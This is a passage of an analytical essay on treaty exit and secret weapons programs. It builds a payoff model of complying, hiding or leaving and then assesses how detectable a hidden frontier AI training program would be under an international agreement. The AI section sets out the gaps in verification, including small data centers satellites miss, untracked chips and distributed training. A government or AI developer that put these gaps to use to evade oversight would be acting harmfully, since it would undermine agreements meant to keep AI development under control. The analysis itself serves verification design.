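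Narang expects a state to hide its nuclear program when it faces a serious threat, has no nuclear-armed ally it trusts to protect it, and has leaders who agree that they want the bomb. The other conditions are that other countries could stop the program by force or sanctions and that no great power will shield it. He counts Iraq, Libya, South Africa and, until 2003, Iran among the hiders. Of the states he puts in this group, only South Africa finished a weapon.

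A lost vote could affect Narang's conditions, though it is not one of them. A censure may make sanctions or an air strike more likely, which gives the state more reason to hide whatever it builds next. This is probably the most plausible way for a vote to lead to secrecy. It depends on what other governments do after the vote, so a censure with no prospect of punishment should have little effect on secrecy.

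The categories describe a state's main approach, not whether it kept secrets. Narang classes the Soviet Union as a sprinter, although Stalin's program was highly secret. He also says that China sheltered North Korea, which still hid plutonium from inspectors.

The Soviet biological program, which lies outside his theory, suggests a reason to hide other than fear of attack. The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, so nobody was going to bomb its laboratories. But the United States had given up its own biological weapons and might have started making them again if the Soviet program had been open. A treaty can therefore give a member a reason to hide a program, because the other members may abandon their restraint if they learn of it.

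### The cases missing from the table

The main weakness of this comparison is that every case was chosen because something went wrong, which can make the conclusions misleading.

The table cannot show whether losing a decision made states more likely to run secret programs or made no difference. Suppose that 50 states lost a decision and 50 did not, and that five in each group ran secret programs. Losing would have made no difference, but a historian who studied only the ten programs would find that half belonged to states that had lost, and might well blame the votes. If only one of the 50 states that never lost had run a secret program, losing would appear to make such programs much more likely.

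The evidence on timing is less affected by this problem, because the order of events in a case does not depend on why historians studied it. Historians looking for cases that went badly would also probably notice a well-documented program that began in response to a lost vote. None of the eight programs began that way, which is some evidence against the pattern.

### Japan's two open exits

Japan has twice left a regime openly after failing to get what it wanted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan demanded equality at talks in London in 1934, but the other two refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. It walked out of a further conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

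In the autumn of 1934, shortly before the notice, the navy had begun designing battleships far above the treaty's size limit. It waited until November 1937, when the limits no longer applied to it, to begin building the first, the *Yamato*. Workers hid the hull behind screens, and official papers understated the size of the guns. In 1938 Japan refused to tell Britain, France and the United States what it was building.

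Japan left the treaty lawfully but still kept its weapons secret. It no longer had to report new warships, and it wanted a head start before its rivals could match their guns. Secrecy after an exit breaks no treaty, but it leaves other countries as poorly informed as a secret violation would.

Japan's second exit took much longer. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling. Japan first objected, then accepted the ban but kept catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial hunting again. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and was out by mid-2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

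The 1982 whaling vote is useful because we can follow all seven states on the losing side, including those that went along with the result. Brazil, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling within about five years. Norway objected in time to be exempt under the treaty, and it still hunts whales as a member. Iceland and Japan eventually left, though Iceland later rejoined. The Soviet Union had caught huge numbers of whales without reporting them, but mostly in the decades before the vote.

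Seven states are too few to give a reliable rate, and evidence from whaling may not apply to weapons. Still, four of the seven gave up the activity the majority had voted to stop, and Japan took 36 years to leave the International Whaling Commission.

States have also given way on nuclear matters. South Korea, which was secretly working toward a bomb in the 1970s, dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure. It depended on the United States for its defense, so it may have complied more to keep its ally than out of respect for a decision. Egypt objected in 1995 to making the NPT permanent while Israel stayed outside it, but the majority was so large that the conference did not need to vote, and Egypt remained in the treaty.

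### How often states leave

Larger samples suggest that exit is uncommon. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 percent, had any withdrawals. Some exits were routine, such as leaving an old labor convention when joining its replacement.

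Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts only unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. It finds 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or about one for every 130. Its stricter definition probably explains much of the difference.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) covers organizations instead of treaties. It counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries, with no upward trend. States are more likely to leave when their preferences are far from those of other members and when their power is declining. A state with outlying preferences has little hope of persuading the other members, and a declining state has less reason to wait than a rising one because it expects to have even less influence later.

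Some researchers see most withdrawals as a last attempt to bargain. They estimate that governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and that about half of the governments that leave later return. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won better terms and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

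Iran's repeated threats to leave the NPT fit this pattern well. Japan's exit from the naval treaties fits only partly, because Japan was an outlier but also a rising power in 1934, which should have given it reason to wait. Its admirals may have expected the United States to outbuild them later, in which case the balance of power they expected mattered more than Japan's recent growth.

### Does majority voting drive states out?

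Researchers disagree about whether states are more likely to leave international organizations that have more authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between authority and withdrawal, and report that states are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) finds that authority does drive states out. Its 188 withdrawals, from 1945 to 2014, come from an earlier dataset by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, so the dispute is largely about how to measure authority.

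*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) distinguishes two kinds of authority. States *delegate* when they hand tasks to an organization's staff or courts, and they *pool* authority when they decide together and give up their national vetoes. A state can therefore belong to an organization with a large, independent staff and still block every important decision.

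Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild count authority as pooled only if an organization makes binding decisions by majority vote. They score delegation from 0 to 6, with three points for an independent secretariat and one each for enforcement, monitoring and dispute settlement.

They then estimated the chance that a member would leave an organization in a given year. With other factors held at their averages, pooling more than doubled that chance, and the chance was almost four times as high with the highest level of delegation as with none. Exit was still very rare, with 188 withdrawals in 162,127 yearly observations, or about one in 860.

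The result for delegation is less certain, because in their data it appeared only after the Cold War. *The tyranny of the majority?*, a separate conference paper by Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler, used more detailed data on major organizations and found that delegation makes exit less likely. It suggests that independent staff tend to produce decisions most members can accept, while majority votes leave a minority facing decisions it opposes. If the two kinds of authority have opposite effects on exit, a measure that combines them could show no effect even though majority voting has one.

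The evidence that majority voting encourages exit is therefore better than the evidence about authority in general, but it is still a correlation. Organizations that vote by majority may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. They are also more likely to have exit clauses, which can make up for the lost veto, but the result held when Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild controlled for these clauses.

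They also found that pooling had a larger effect on democracies, whose governments have to answer to voters for decisions they could not block. For autocracies, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Most of the governments in the table of secret programs were autocracies, so even if majority voting does affect exit, we may learn little from that about states like them.

The two teams agree that outliers are more likely to leave but disagree about the effect of declining power. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find no significant effect, but they measured year-to-year changes in a state's military capabilities, which would barely show a decline that took decades. Their estimate suggests that declining states exit more often, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

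### From all organizations to arms control

These findings apply only partly to arms control. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count organizations that have a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The whaling commission and the IAEA qualify, but the NPT has no secretariat of its own, and neither did the naval treaties. Their definition therefore covers North Korea's 1994 exit from the IAEA but not its far more important exit from the NPT. Helfer and Schmidt count treaties, which fits the cases here better, but they combine arms control with agreements on subjects ranging from labor to shipping.

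The finding about outliers probably applies to arms treaties too, because it depends on a state having little hope of persuading the others, whatever the subject. The rate at which states return is a less reliable guide. A government that leaves a cultural body and comes back after twenty years has done limited harm, but one that leaves an arms treaty needs to stay out only long enough to build the weapon. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has not returned.

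States may also weigh the consequences of leaving differently. Schmidt finds that in the seven years after an exit, the remaining members of the treaty ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that left, while countries outside the treaty show no similar reaction. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduces cooperation on other subjects. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) add in *Exit from International Organizations* that departing states are more likely to have their political risk ratings downgraded and less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. These consequences might deter a government annoyed about its membership fees, but probably not one that thinks its survival depends on a weapon.

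None of these datasets counts secret violations, which is their biggest gap. They cannot show whether outvoted states that stay in a treaty comply or cheat, or whether making exit harder would lead more of them to cheat. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention, so a count of withdrawals would not distinguish it from a member that complied.

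## A model of complying, hiding and leaving

A simple model can show when making exit harder should lead more states to cheat, which we cannot learn from counts of treaty exits. Political scientists have modeled why states join organizations that can outvote them, and we can add secret cheating to their model.

### How a minority protects itself when it joins

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, ask why weak states join organizations that stronger states will dominate. They answer that the founding treaty protects weak states with either a veto or a right to leave.

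An earlier working paper, also called *Insuring the weak*, sets out the formal model. It divides the members into a majority, which can win any vote, and a minority. A powerful country with unusual preferences can belong to the minority. Once the organization is running, the majority proposes a policy that benefits itself and harms the minority by the same amount. The minority then decides how to respond.

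Three quantities matter, renamed here to match the extension further on:

- B is what the minority gains from the organization's original policies.
- W is what it loses by leaving without a legal right to do so, for example in reputation.
- G is what it gains by leaving while the others stay bound. If states have agreed to limit their weapons, one that leaves can arm while the rest do not.

We can solve the model backward, by working out what the minority would accept and then what the majority would propose. Both sides know all the numbers, so the majority proposes the harshest policy that the minority will accept.

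If the minority has neither a veto nor an exit right, it gets G − W by leaving, so the majority needs to let it keep no more than that. With an exit right, the minority can leave without losing W, so the majority has to let it keep G. With a veto, the minority blocks the policy and keeps B. The table shows the results when each side gains 10 from the original policies and W is 4.

| Minority's protection | Minority and majority payoffs if G = 2 | Minority and majority payoffs if G = 6 |
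|---|---|---|
| Neither right | −2 and 22 | 2 and 18 |
| Exit right | 2 and 18 | 6 and 14 |
| Veto | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

States can foresee these results before they join, and a state that stays out gets zero. When G is 2, the minority refuses to join without protection because it would end up with −2. The majority therefore offers an exit right, because it keeps 18 that way and would keep only 10 if it offered a veto. This assumes that the majority makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the minority made the offer, it would ask for a veto.

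When G is 6, the majority offers neither right and the minority joins anyway. The minority would gain 6 and lose only 4 by leaving, so its threat to leave is believable even without a legal right to do so, and the majority has to treat it well enough to keep it in. An exit right would only force the majority to give up another 4. In general, founders in the model grant neither right when G is at least as large as W, provided the organization is worth enough to the minority for it to stay.

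If G is smaller than W but larger than B, the minority would immediately use a right to exit, so the majority grants it a veto instead.

In this model, states that joined voluntarily almost never use their exit rights, because the majority holds back to keep them in. The low exit rates in the larger samples are therefore poor evidence that exit clauses have no effect. Some officials have reasoned the same way. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a research summary by Daßler and colleagues, quotes an adviser to the US State Department on the founding of the International Monetary Fund in 1944. He thought small countries' freedom to withdraw would restrain the countries with the most votes.

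### Exit clauses in 264 organizations

The working paper compares the voting rules of 264 organizations with whether their founding treaties had an exit clause.

| Voting rule | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The published article gives its period as 1945 to 2005 and the working paper extends to 2014, but the shares are the same in both. The theory predicts this pattern because a state with a veto has less need of an exit clause, and small states have most to fear from weighted votes, which usually favor the powerful. After adjusting for differences in membership and subject, Daßler and colleagues estimate that the probability of an exit clause is about 70 percent if an organization can outvote its members and about 40 percent if it cannot.

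They do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at once, but evidence from one negotiation supports their explanation. *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* examines the positions of 94 delegates to the convention that drafted the European Union's exit clause and concludes that prospective members may insist on a right to leave, especially if they will have no veto over later policy.

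The prediction that some founders grant neither right has much less support. Of the 170 organizations that could outvote a member, 63 had no exit clause. If the theory is right, members of those 63 should gain a lot by defecting. The working paper tests this indirectly, by assuming that organizations with enforcement powers are the ones where defection is tempting, and finds no significant link between those powers and exit clauses. The test is weak because founders do not always provide enforcement where they need it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, had no inspectors even though its members had plenty of opportunity to cheat.

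Results for security organizations would be more relevant here, but that row of the working paper's table may be a copying error. Its figures are identical to those for finance, and the text mentions only trade and finance. If the row is correct, security organizations are more likely to have exit clauses, which would count against the prediction.

The NPT does not fit the prediction either. A state that leaves it may gain a great deal while others stay bound, yet the treaty has an exit clause and its amendments bind only the members that accept them. This is possibly because its negotiators needed the signatures of governments that could have refused harsher terms. The IAEA Statute is closer to the model's more common outcome, because an amendment can bind a member that opposes it, and that member may then leave.

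Some treaties let a state leave more easily after losing a vote than when it is trying to escape an investigation. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a member must normally give a year's notice before leaving, and withdrawal does not end cases already under way. But a member that loses a vote on an amendment can leave immediately.

A determined state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The World Health Organization's founding treaty had none, but the Soviet Union announced its withdrawal in 1949, and its allies soon followed.

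### Adding the option to hide

In the model so far, the minority can accept a policy, veto it or leave, and everyone can see which it does. The extension below adds secret cheating. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it. It leaves out the bargaining over policy and follows a single state that has to decide what to do after a decision:

- Complying pays B.
- Hiding pays B + (1 − p)G − pS.
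- Leaving pays G − W.

B is still the value of membership, and G is now the value of the work that the regime forbids. The detection probability, p, is the chance that others find the hidden work before the state gets what it wants from it. S is the penalty if they do. W now covers all the harm the state suffers from leaving, including sanctions and lost cooperation, even when the exit is legal. The drop in later agreements that Schmidt measured would be a small part of W.

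A state that hides keeps its membership benefits, gains G if nobody finds the work and loses S if somebody does. Hiding is therefore better than complying when (1 − p)G is larger than pS, that is, when p is below G/(G + S). If G and S are equal, the state hides whenever it expects to be caught less than half the time.

A state that could keep its membership and do the forbidden work without risk would get B + G. Compared with that, a state loses G by complying, B + W by leaving, and p(G + S) on average by hiding. It picks the option with the smallest loss.

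### From open exit to hiding

Suppose membership is worth 5 and the penalty is 12. In the first two rows of the table, the forbidden work is worth only 3, perhaps because the state can get most of what it wants lawfully. The regime then refuses the state permission for something important, and the value of the forbidden work rises to 12.

| G | p | W | Comply | Hide | Leave | What the state does |
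|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | −1 | Complies |
| 3 | 0.45 | 10 | 5 | 1.25 | −7 | Complies |
| 12 | 0.45 | 4 | 5 | 6.2 | 8 | Leaves |
| 12 | 0.45 | 10 | 5 | 6.2 | 2 | Hides |
| 12 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | 8 | Leaves |
| 12 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 2 | Complies |

After the refusal, the state leaves if its loss from exit is 4 and hides if the loss is 10. If detection does not improve, raising the loss above 5.8 turns an open departure into a secret program, and raising it further does not stop the hiding.

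Better detection alone can lead the state to leave the treaty instead of hiding. When the state would lose 4 by leaving, it hides if the detection probability is below 0.375 and leaves if the probability is higher. North Korea's behavior in 1993 looks a little like this. Once inspectors' samples had shown that its declaration was false, it had much less to gain by hiding inside the treaty, and it announced that it was leaving. In the example, the state complies after the refusal only if the detection probability is at least 0.5 and it would lose at least 7 by leaving.

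This is a reason for caution about a reform that Daßler and colleagues suggest. They argue that exit clauses could include special penalties for powerful members, to limit withdrawals as power shifts between countries. That may work well for a body like the IMF, where leaving secretly makes little sense. In arms control, it could keep a government in the treaty while it moves its weapons program into hiding.

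The example depends heavily on the assumption that a refusal raises G from 3 to 12. In the historical cases, G was usually high long before the vote because of a foreign threat or an ambition at home. For a refusal to cause a secret program, losing the vote would have to make the forbidden work much more valuable to the state, and hiding the work would have to be worth the risk. The model identifies these conditions but is not evidence that refusals cause secret programs.

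### Penalties, benefits and the decision to join

A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but only up to a point. With a detection probability of 0.45 and an exit cost of 10, a penalty just under 15 would stop the state from hiding. If the detection probability were 0.1, the penalty would have to be 108, or nine times the value of the forbidden work. Few governments could impose such a penalty on a large country, especially one with a Security Council veto. The Soviet Union had that veto, and its biological program had a low chance of being detected, so even a modest military benefit could have made hiding worthwhile.

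Greater membership benefits discourage leaving but not hiding, because a state that hides gets the same benefits as one that complies. Offering a suspicious state more technology or aid may therefore keep it in the treaty without making it comply. The offer discourages hiding only if the state would lose the benefits when caught, in which case they also belong in S.

The numbers so far apply to a state that is already a member, but a government can also refuse to join. A model posted on an online forum in 2026 treats joining and obeying as separate decisions, though it is about AI developers rather than states. It also allows for the regime punishing an honest member by mistake. Because of that risk, heavier penalties drive away honest members as well as cheats. Better detection avoids this problem as long as it does not produce more false accusations.

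Suppose that, in the example, such errors give an honest state a 6 percent chance of suffering the penalty. Before any refusal, the state could stay outside and do the forbidden work openly for a payoff of 3. It joins only if the penalty is below about 33, because above that the risk of a false accusation cancels the advantage of membership. If the detection probability is 0.45, the penalty must be above about 17 to stop the state from hiding after a refusal. Any penalty between about 17 and 33 satisfies both conditions.

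If the detection probability falls to 0.3, only a penalty above 35 would stop the hiding, but a penalty that high would keep the state from joining, so no penalty works. Even this result is too optimistic, because a government that foresaw the refusal would want better terms before joining. Heavy losses from leaving would make it even less willing to join, which is why weak states ask for exit clauses in the first place.

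In the forum model, membership also becomes more valuable as the regime covers more of the world's capacity. If that is right, one large state's departure lowers B for every state that stays and may lead others to leave.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is probably that governments have to guess the detection probability. If the true figure is 0.6 but a government believes it is 0.45, it will hide when exit costs 10, and others will probably catch it, whereas it would have complied if it had known the true figure. Inspectors might therefore deter more cheating by showing what they can detect, but this may also teach governments how to avoid detection. India learned from the American satellite images of 1995 what it needed to conceal in 1998.

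The model also treats detection as a single draw, although a longer program gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they have an independent 10 percent chance each year, their chance of finding it is 41 percent over five years and 52 percent over seven. In the example, when exit reduces the state's payoff by 10, that difference would be enough to change the state's choice from hiding to complying. A technology that lets a state finish sooner makes hiding more attractive even if the inspectors are just as good.

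States also don't weigh gains and losses as a single person would. Daßler and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out leaders who care about reelection or private benefits. The problem is worse for secret programs, because the officials who gain from one may not be those who suffer if it is exposed. Soviet biologists got laboratories and money from the biological weapons program, while diplomats had to deny that it existed. A penalty that would hurt the whole country may therefore not worry the faction in charge.

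States can also stay in a regime and resist openly, as Iran mostly has. *How negative institutional power moderates contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) links how dissatisfied states challenge institutions to their opportunities to avoid outcomes they do not want. Open resistance can win concessions without the risks of hiding or the drawbacks of leaving, so a model limited to complying, hiding and leaving will exaggerate how often states hide or leave after losing a decision.

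Finally, other countries may attack before a program succeeds. If they attack only secret sites, the threat adds to S and makes hiding less attractive. If they attack declared sites, complying becomes more dangerous. In the last row of the table, complying beats hiding by 2.4, so the state would hide if its expected loss from attacks on declared sites exceeded 2.4 and it thought its secret sites were safer.

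## How hard a frontier AI program would be to hide

In the model, a state hides forbidden work when the detection probability is below G/(G + S). Past cases cannot show what that probability would be for AI, because no treaty limits AI training and no inspector has had to search for a secret program. Researchers have instead estimated what evidence a large AI project would leave. Their work suggests that inspectors could probably track new chips from the factory and monitor known data centers, but could not count on finding a hidden site with 10,000 chips or fewer. Small-scale research on new methods would be even harder to detect.

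### What a secret program would need

A frontier program needs specialized chips, a great deal of electricity, buildings and skilled people.

The chips are the hardest of these to obtain unnoticed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record every new chip.

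Analysts often measure computing sites in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts day and night. A power company would notice that, but smelters, large hospitals and ordinary data centers also use a lot of power around the clock. Inspectors can therefore use power records to choose which sites to visit, but not to determine what the computers there are doing.

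The people who work on a program may reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as the people who built and maintained the data centers.

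The finished model leaves much less evidence. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can copy them.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the technical problem into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips within the rules
- tracking new chips until they reach a monitored site
- finding chips that are hidden from the monitors

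Some argue that as the computing limit falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical before other enforcement measures do. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one whatever the limit is, and can have a data center switched off if they cannot tell what it is doing. They can also track new chips individually, and governments could stop production at the few factories involved. Hidden chips are harder to find under a lower limit because a smaller site leaves fewer traces and could fit in many more buildings.

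Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to be technically feasible, but nobody has built such a system. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Those obstacles could matter more than the technical ones. In 1993, for example, the IAEA knew which two North Korean sites it wanted to inspect, but North Korea refused to let it in.

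### What the chip count shows

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

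If the production figures are right, the ceiling rules out anyone having assembled five million chips of unknown ownership. It does not show that a million chips are hidden, because many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to small firms that nobody has looked into. A single site with a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 megawatts, a hundred times the load of a site that satellites can already find, so a hidden stock of that size would almost certainly have to be spread over many places.

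The ceiling is a much weaker limit on what a government could hide. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI has located only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites it could check from public sources, so a fuller search would find more. But a government could cheat by using chips that belong to its own companies, which the count includes as traced. The ceiling could therefore be far too low for a state with a large AI industry.

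An agreement could make the search easier over time. If inspectors tracked every chip made after the agreement took effect, they would only need to find hidden chips made earlier, and that stock could not grow.

### What satellites can see

Satellites can search a country without its permission. In one openly published test, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, while small ones look much like other commercial buildings.

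Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four small sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But nobody had tried to hide the data centers in the test. They write that if a government did try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

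Inspectors who recognize a data center must also find out what it is used for. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Most were doing ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. Inspectors could plausibly visit every large site, but they would need some other reason to pick out a small one.

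Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for buildings. They think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many such clusters, twenty of which would have as many chips as one site of 100,000. They therefore want inspectors to track chips and use the search for secret data centers only as a supplement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their doubts are more credible because they count against their colleagues' proposal, but they are expert judgment rather than measurement.

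The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Koopmanschap and Barten ask what inspectors can find at a single site, while Scher and Thiergart ask whether a determined government could get around the search. Sites above 10 megawatts could be fairly easy to find, but a government could still evade the search by not building any that large.

### Monitoring devices and people who talk

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use equipment:

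- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use

The other three depend on people and intelligence:

- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national governments

Each layer is meant to detect violations without the others. The equipment would mostly check known data centers, although chips could also be designed to block unapproved work wherever they are.

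The researchers point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching forbidden training in a declared data center but a 30 percent chance of finding a secret one, a government that knows this will build in secret. The chance of catching it is then 30 percent, and better sensors in declared data centers would not raise it.

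Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and hackers have broken similar security features on other chips. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect governments to be able to defeat the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed.

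The three layers of detection that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies) could start almost at once, but their reliability is uncertain. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a program, the chance that at least one would succeed is 66 percent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a small, loyal and closely watched team would be harder to expose by any of the three. The combined chance might then be only a little above 30 percent.

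The number of people a program needs may be an unreliable guide to how hard it is to hide. Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid very large weapons programs for years, and both could threaten anyone who talked, as many governments still can. The contributor lists for AI models may also overstate how many people a secret program needs, because they come from companies that had no reason to keep the projects small. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret program will need fewer people.

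National intelligence is probably the best way to find an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments instead of finding them itself. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. An international body that relied on tips from governments would have to persuade its members that the country supplying them was not inventing or withholding evidence. The IAEA faced a similar problem when North Korea objected to its use of satellite pictures from a third party.

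### Limits on research

A limit on computing weakens as researchers learn to train better models with fewer chips, so some proposals would also restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help check compliance, from property searches to automated code reviews.

Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. Scher cites a study that found about half the technical advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips.

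If inspectors monitor all the largest clusters, they can review the code for each training run and look for previously unknown methods. A secret laboratory could still invent such a method, but using it on a monitored cluster would risk discovery. The review would miss a program that did both its research and its training at secret sites, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem for verification.

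The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for the researchers who matter to frontier AI, although the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. He also guesses that outlawing the research would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The estimate is more believable for companies and universities than for a secret government program, whose staff would have little reason to fear prosecution by the government employing them.

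Some of Scher's measures have precedents in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. No member has used that power, and the IAEA has rarely demanded special inspections, so a strong right of entry in an AI agreement might also go unused.

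### How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons

Inspectors would have one large advantage over their nuclear counterparts because advanced chips come from few suppliers. North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for any country to build secretly now, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Libya bought centrifuge parts through a network that reached thirteen countries, while a buyer of AI chips would have far fewer suppliers to choose from. However, millions of chips are already in circulation, and nobody tracked them all as the IAEA tracks declared plutonium.

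In other ways AI is harder to inspect. Nuclear work leaves traces of uranium or plutonium that inspectors can sample, and such samples exposed North Korea's false declaration. AI training leaves no similar residue. The same chips can train a forbidden model or do permitted work, so inspectors who find them still have to establish what they are for. Inspectors of a biological laboratory would have the same difficulty. AI inspectors might do somewhat better, because computers can keep detailed records of their work, but only if the inspectors can trust those records.

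A bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so nuclear inspectors know roughly how much missing material should worry them. Inspectors of AI programs would also have to keep lowering their threshold for missing chips, because the number needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year.

A trained model can also be copied, much as a microbe can be grown from a small sample. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could check what had happened to the uranium. But if a government agreed to delete a forbidden model, inspectors could not be sure it had deleted every copy. They could still restrict the model's use to some extent, because running many copies of a large model takes a lot of chips.

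### Would inspectors find it in time?

Whether detection comes in time depends partly on where the computing limit is set. The limits in four proposals collected by Koopmanschap and Barten range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations for a single training run. The table shows estimates of how long it would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

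| Limit on a training run | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

Under either of the two lower limits, inspectors would have little hope of catching a run in progress and would need to find the chips before it started. The highest limit is easier to enforce because a run on 10,000 chips would take too long to be much use, and a site with 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts. But that limit also permits more powerful models, so it may be too high to be safe. A government would probably need many experiments before it had the model it wanted, which would give inspectors more time than the table suggests.

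That extra time shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Satellites should easily detect a site with 100,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,000. The estimate dates from 2024 and could now be too high or too low. Limits on research might slow the trend, while AI systems that do research could speed it up.

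Inspectors need time to prepare as well. Scher and Thiergart expect that adding secure monitoring devices to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing most chips with more secure designs would take two to five. Governments that waited for a treaty before developing this equipment would at first have to rely on cameras, visits and informants. Meanwhile, if efficiency tripled each year, the number of chips needed would fall by a factor of 27 in three years.

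We don't know how long a government would need to build a secret data center, because companies built the known examples openly. Suppose construction took a year and training another four months. If others had a 10 percent chance of discovering the program each year, they would have about a 13 percent chance of finding it before training ended. For an even chance, the annual chance would have to be about 40 percent. If the site already existed, others would have less time to find the program.

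Foreign governments have rarely found secret weapons programs quickly. Satellites spotted South Africa's test site three years after the prime minister approved it, and Libya's nuclear program lasted about two decades. An AI agreement with good chip tracking could do better, because it might detect missing chips before a secret site was running. Without that warning, inspectors would probably have to find an AI program much faster than anyone found most nuclear and biological programs.

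Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. For that purpose, inspectors would have to find the largest hidden clusters before they produced systems as capable as the monitored ones, but could miss some small clusters.

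## Voting and exit rules for approving AI scale-up

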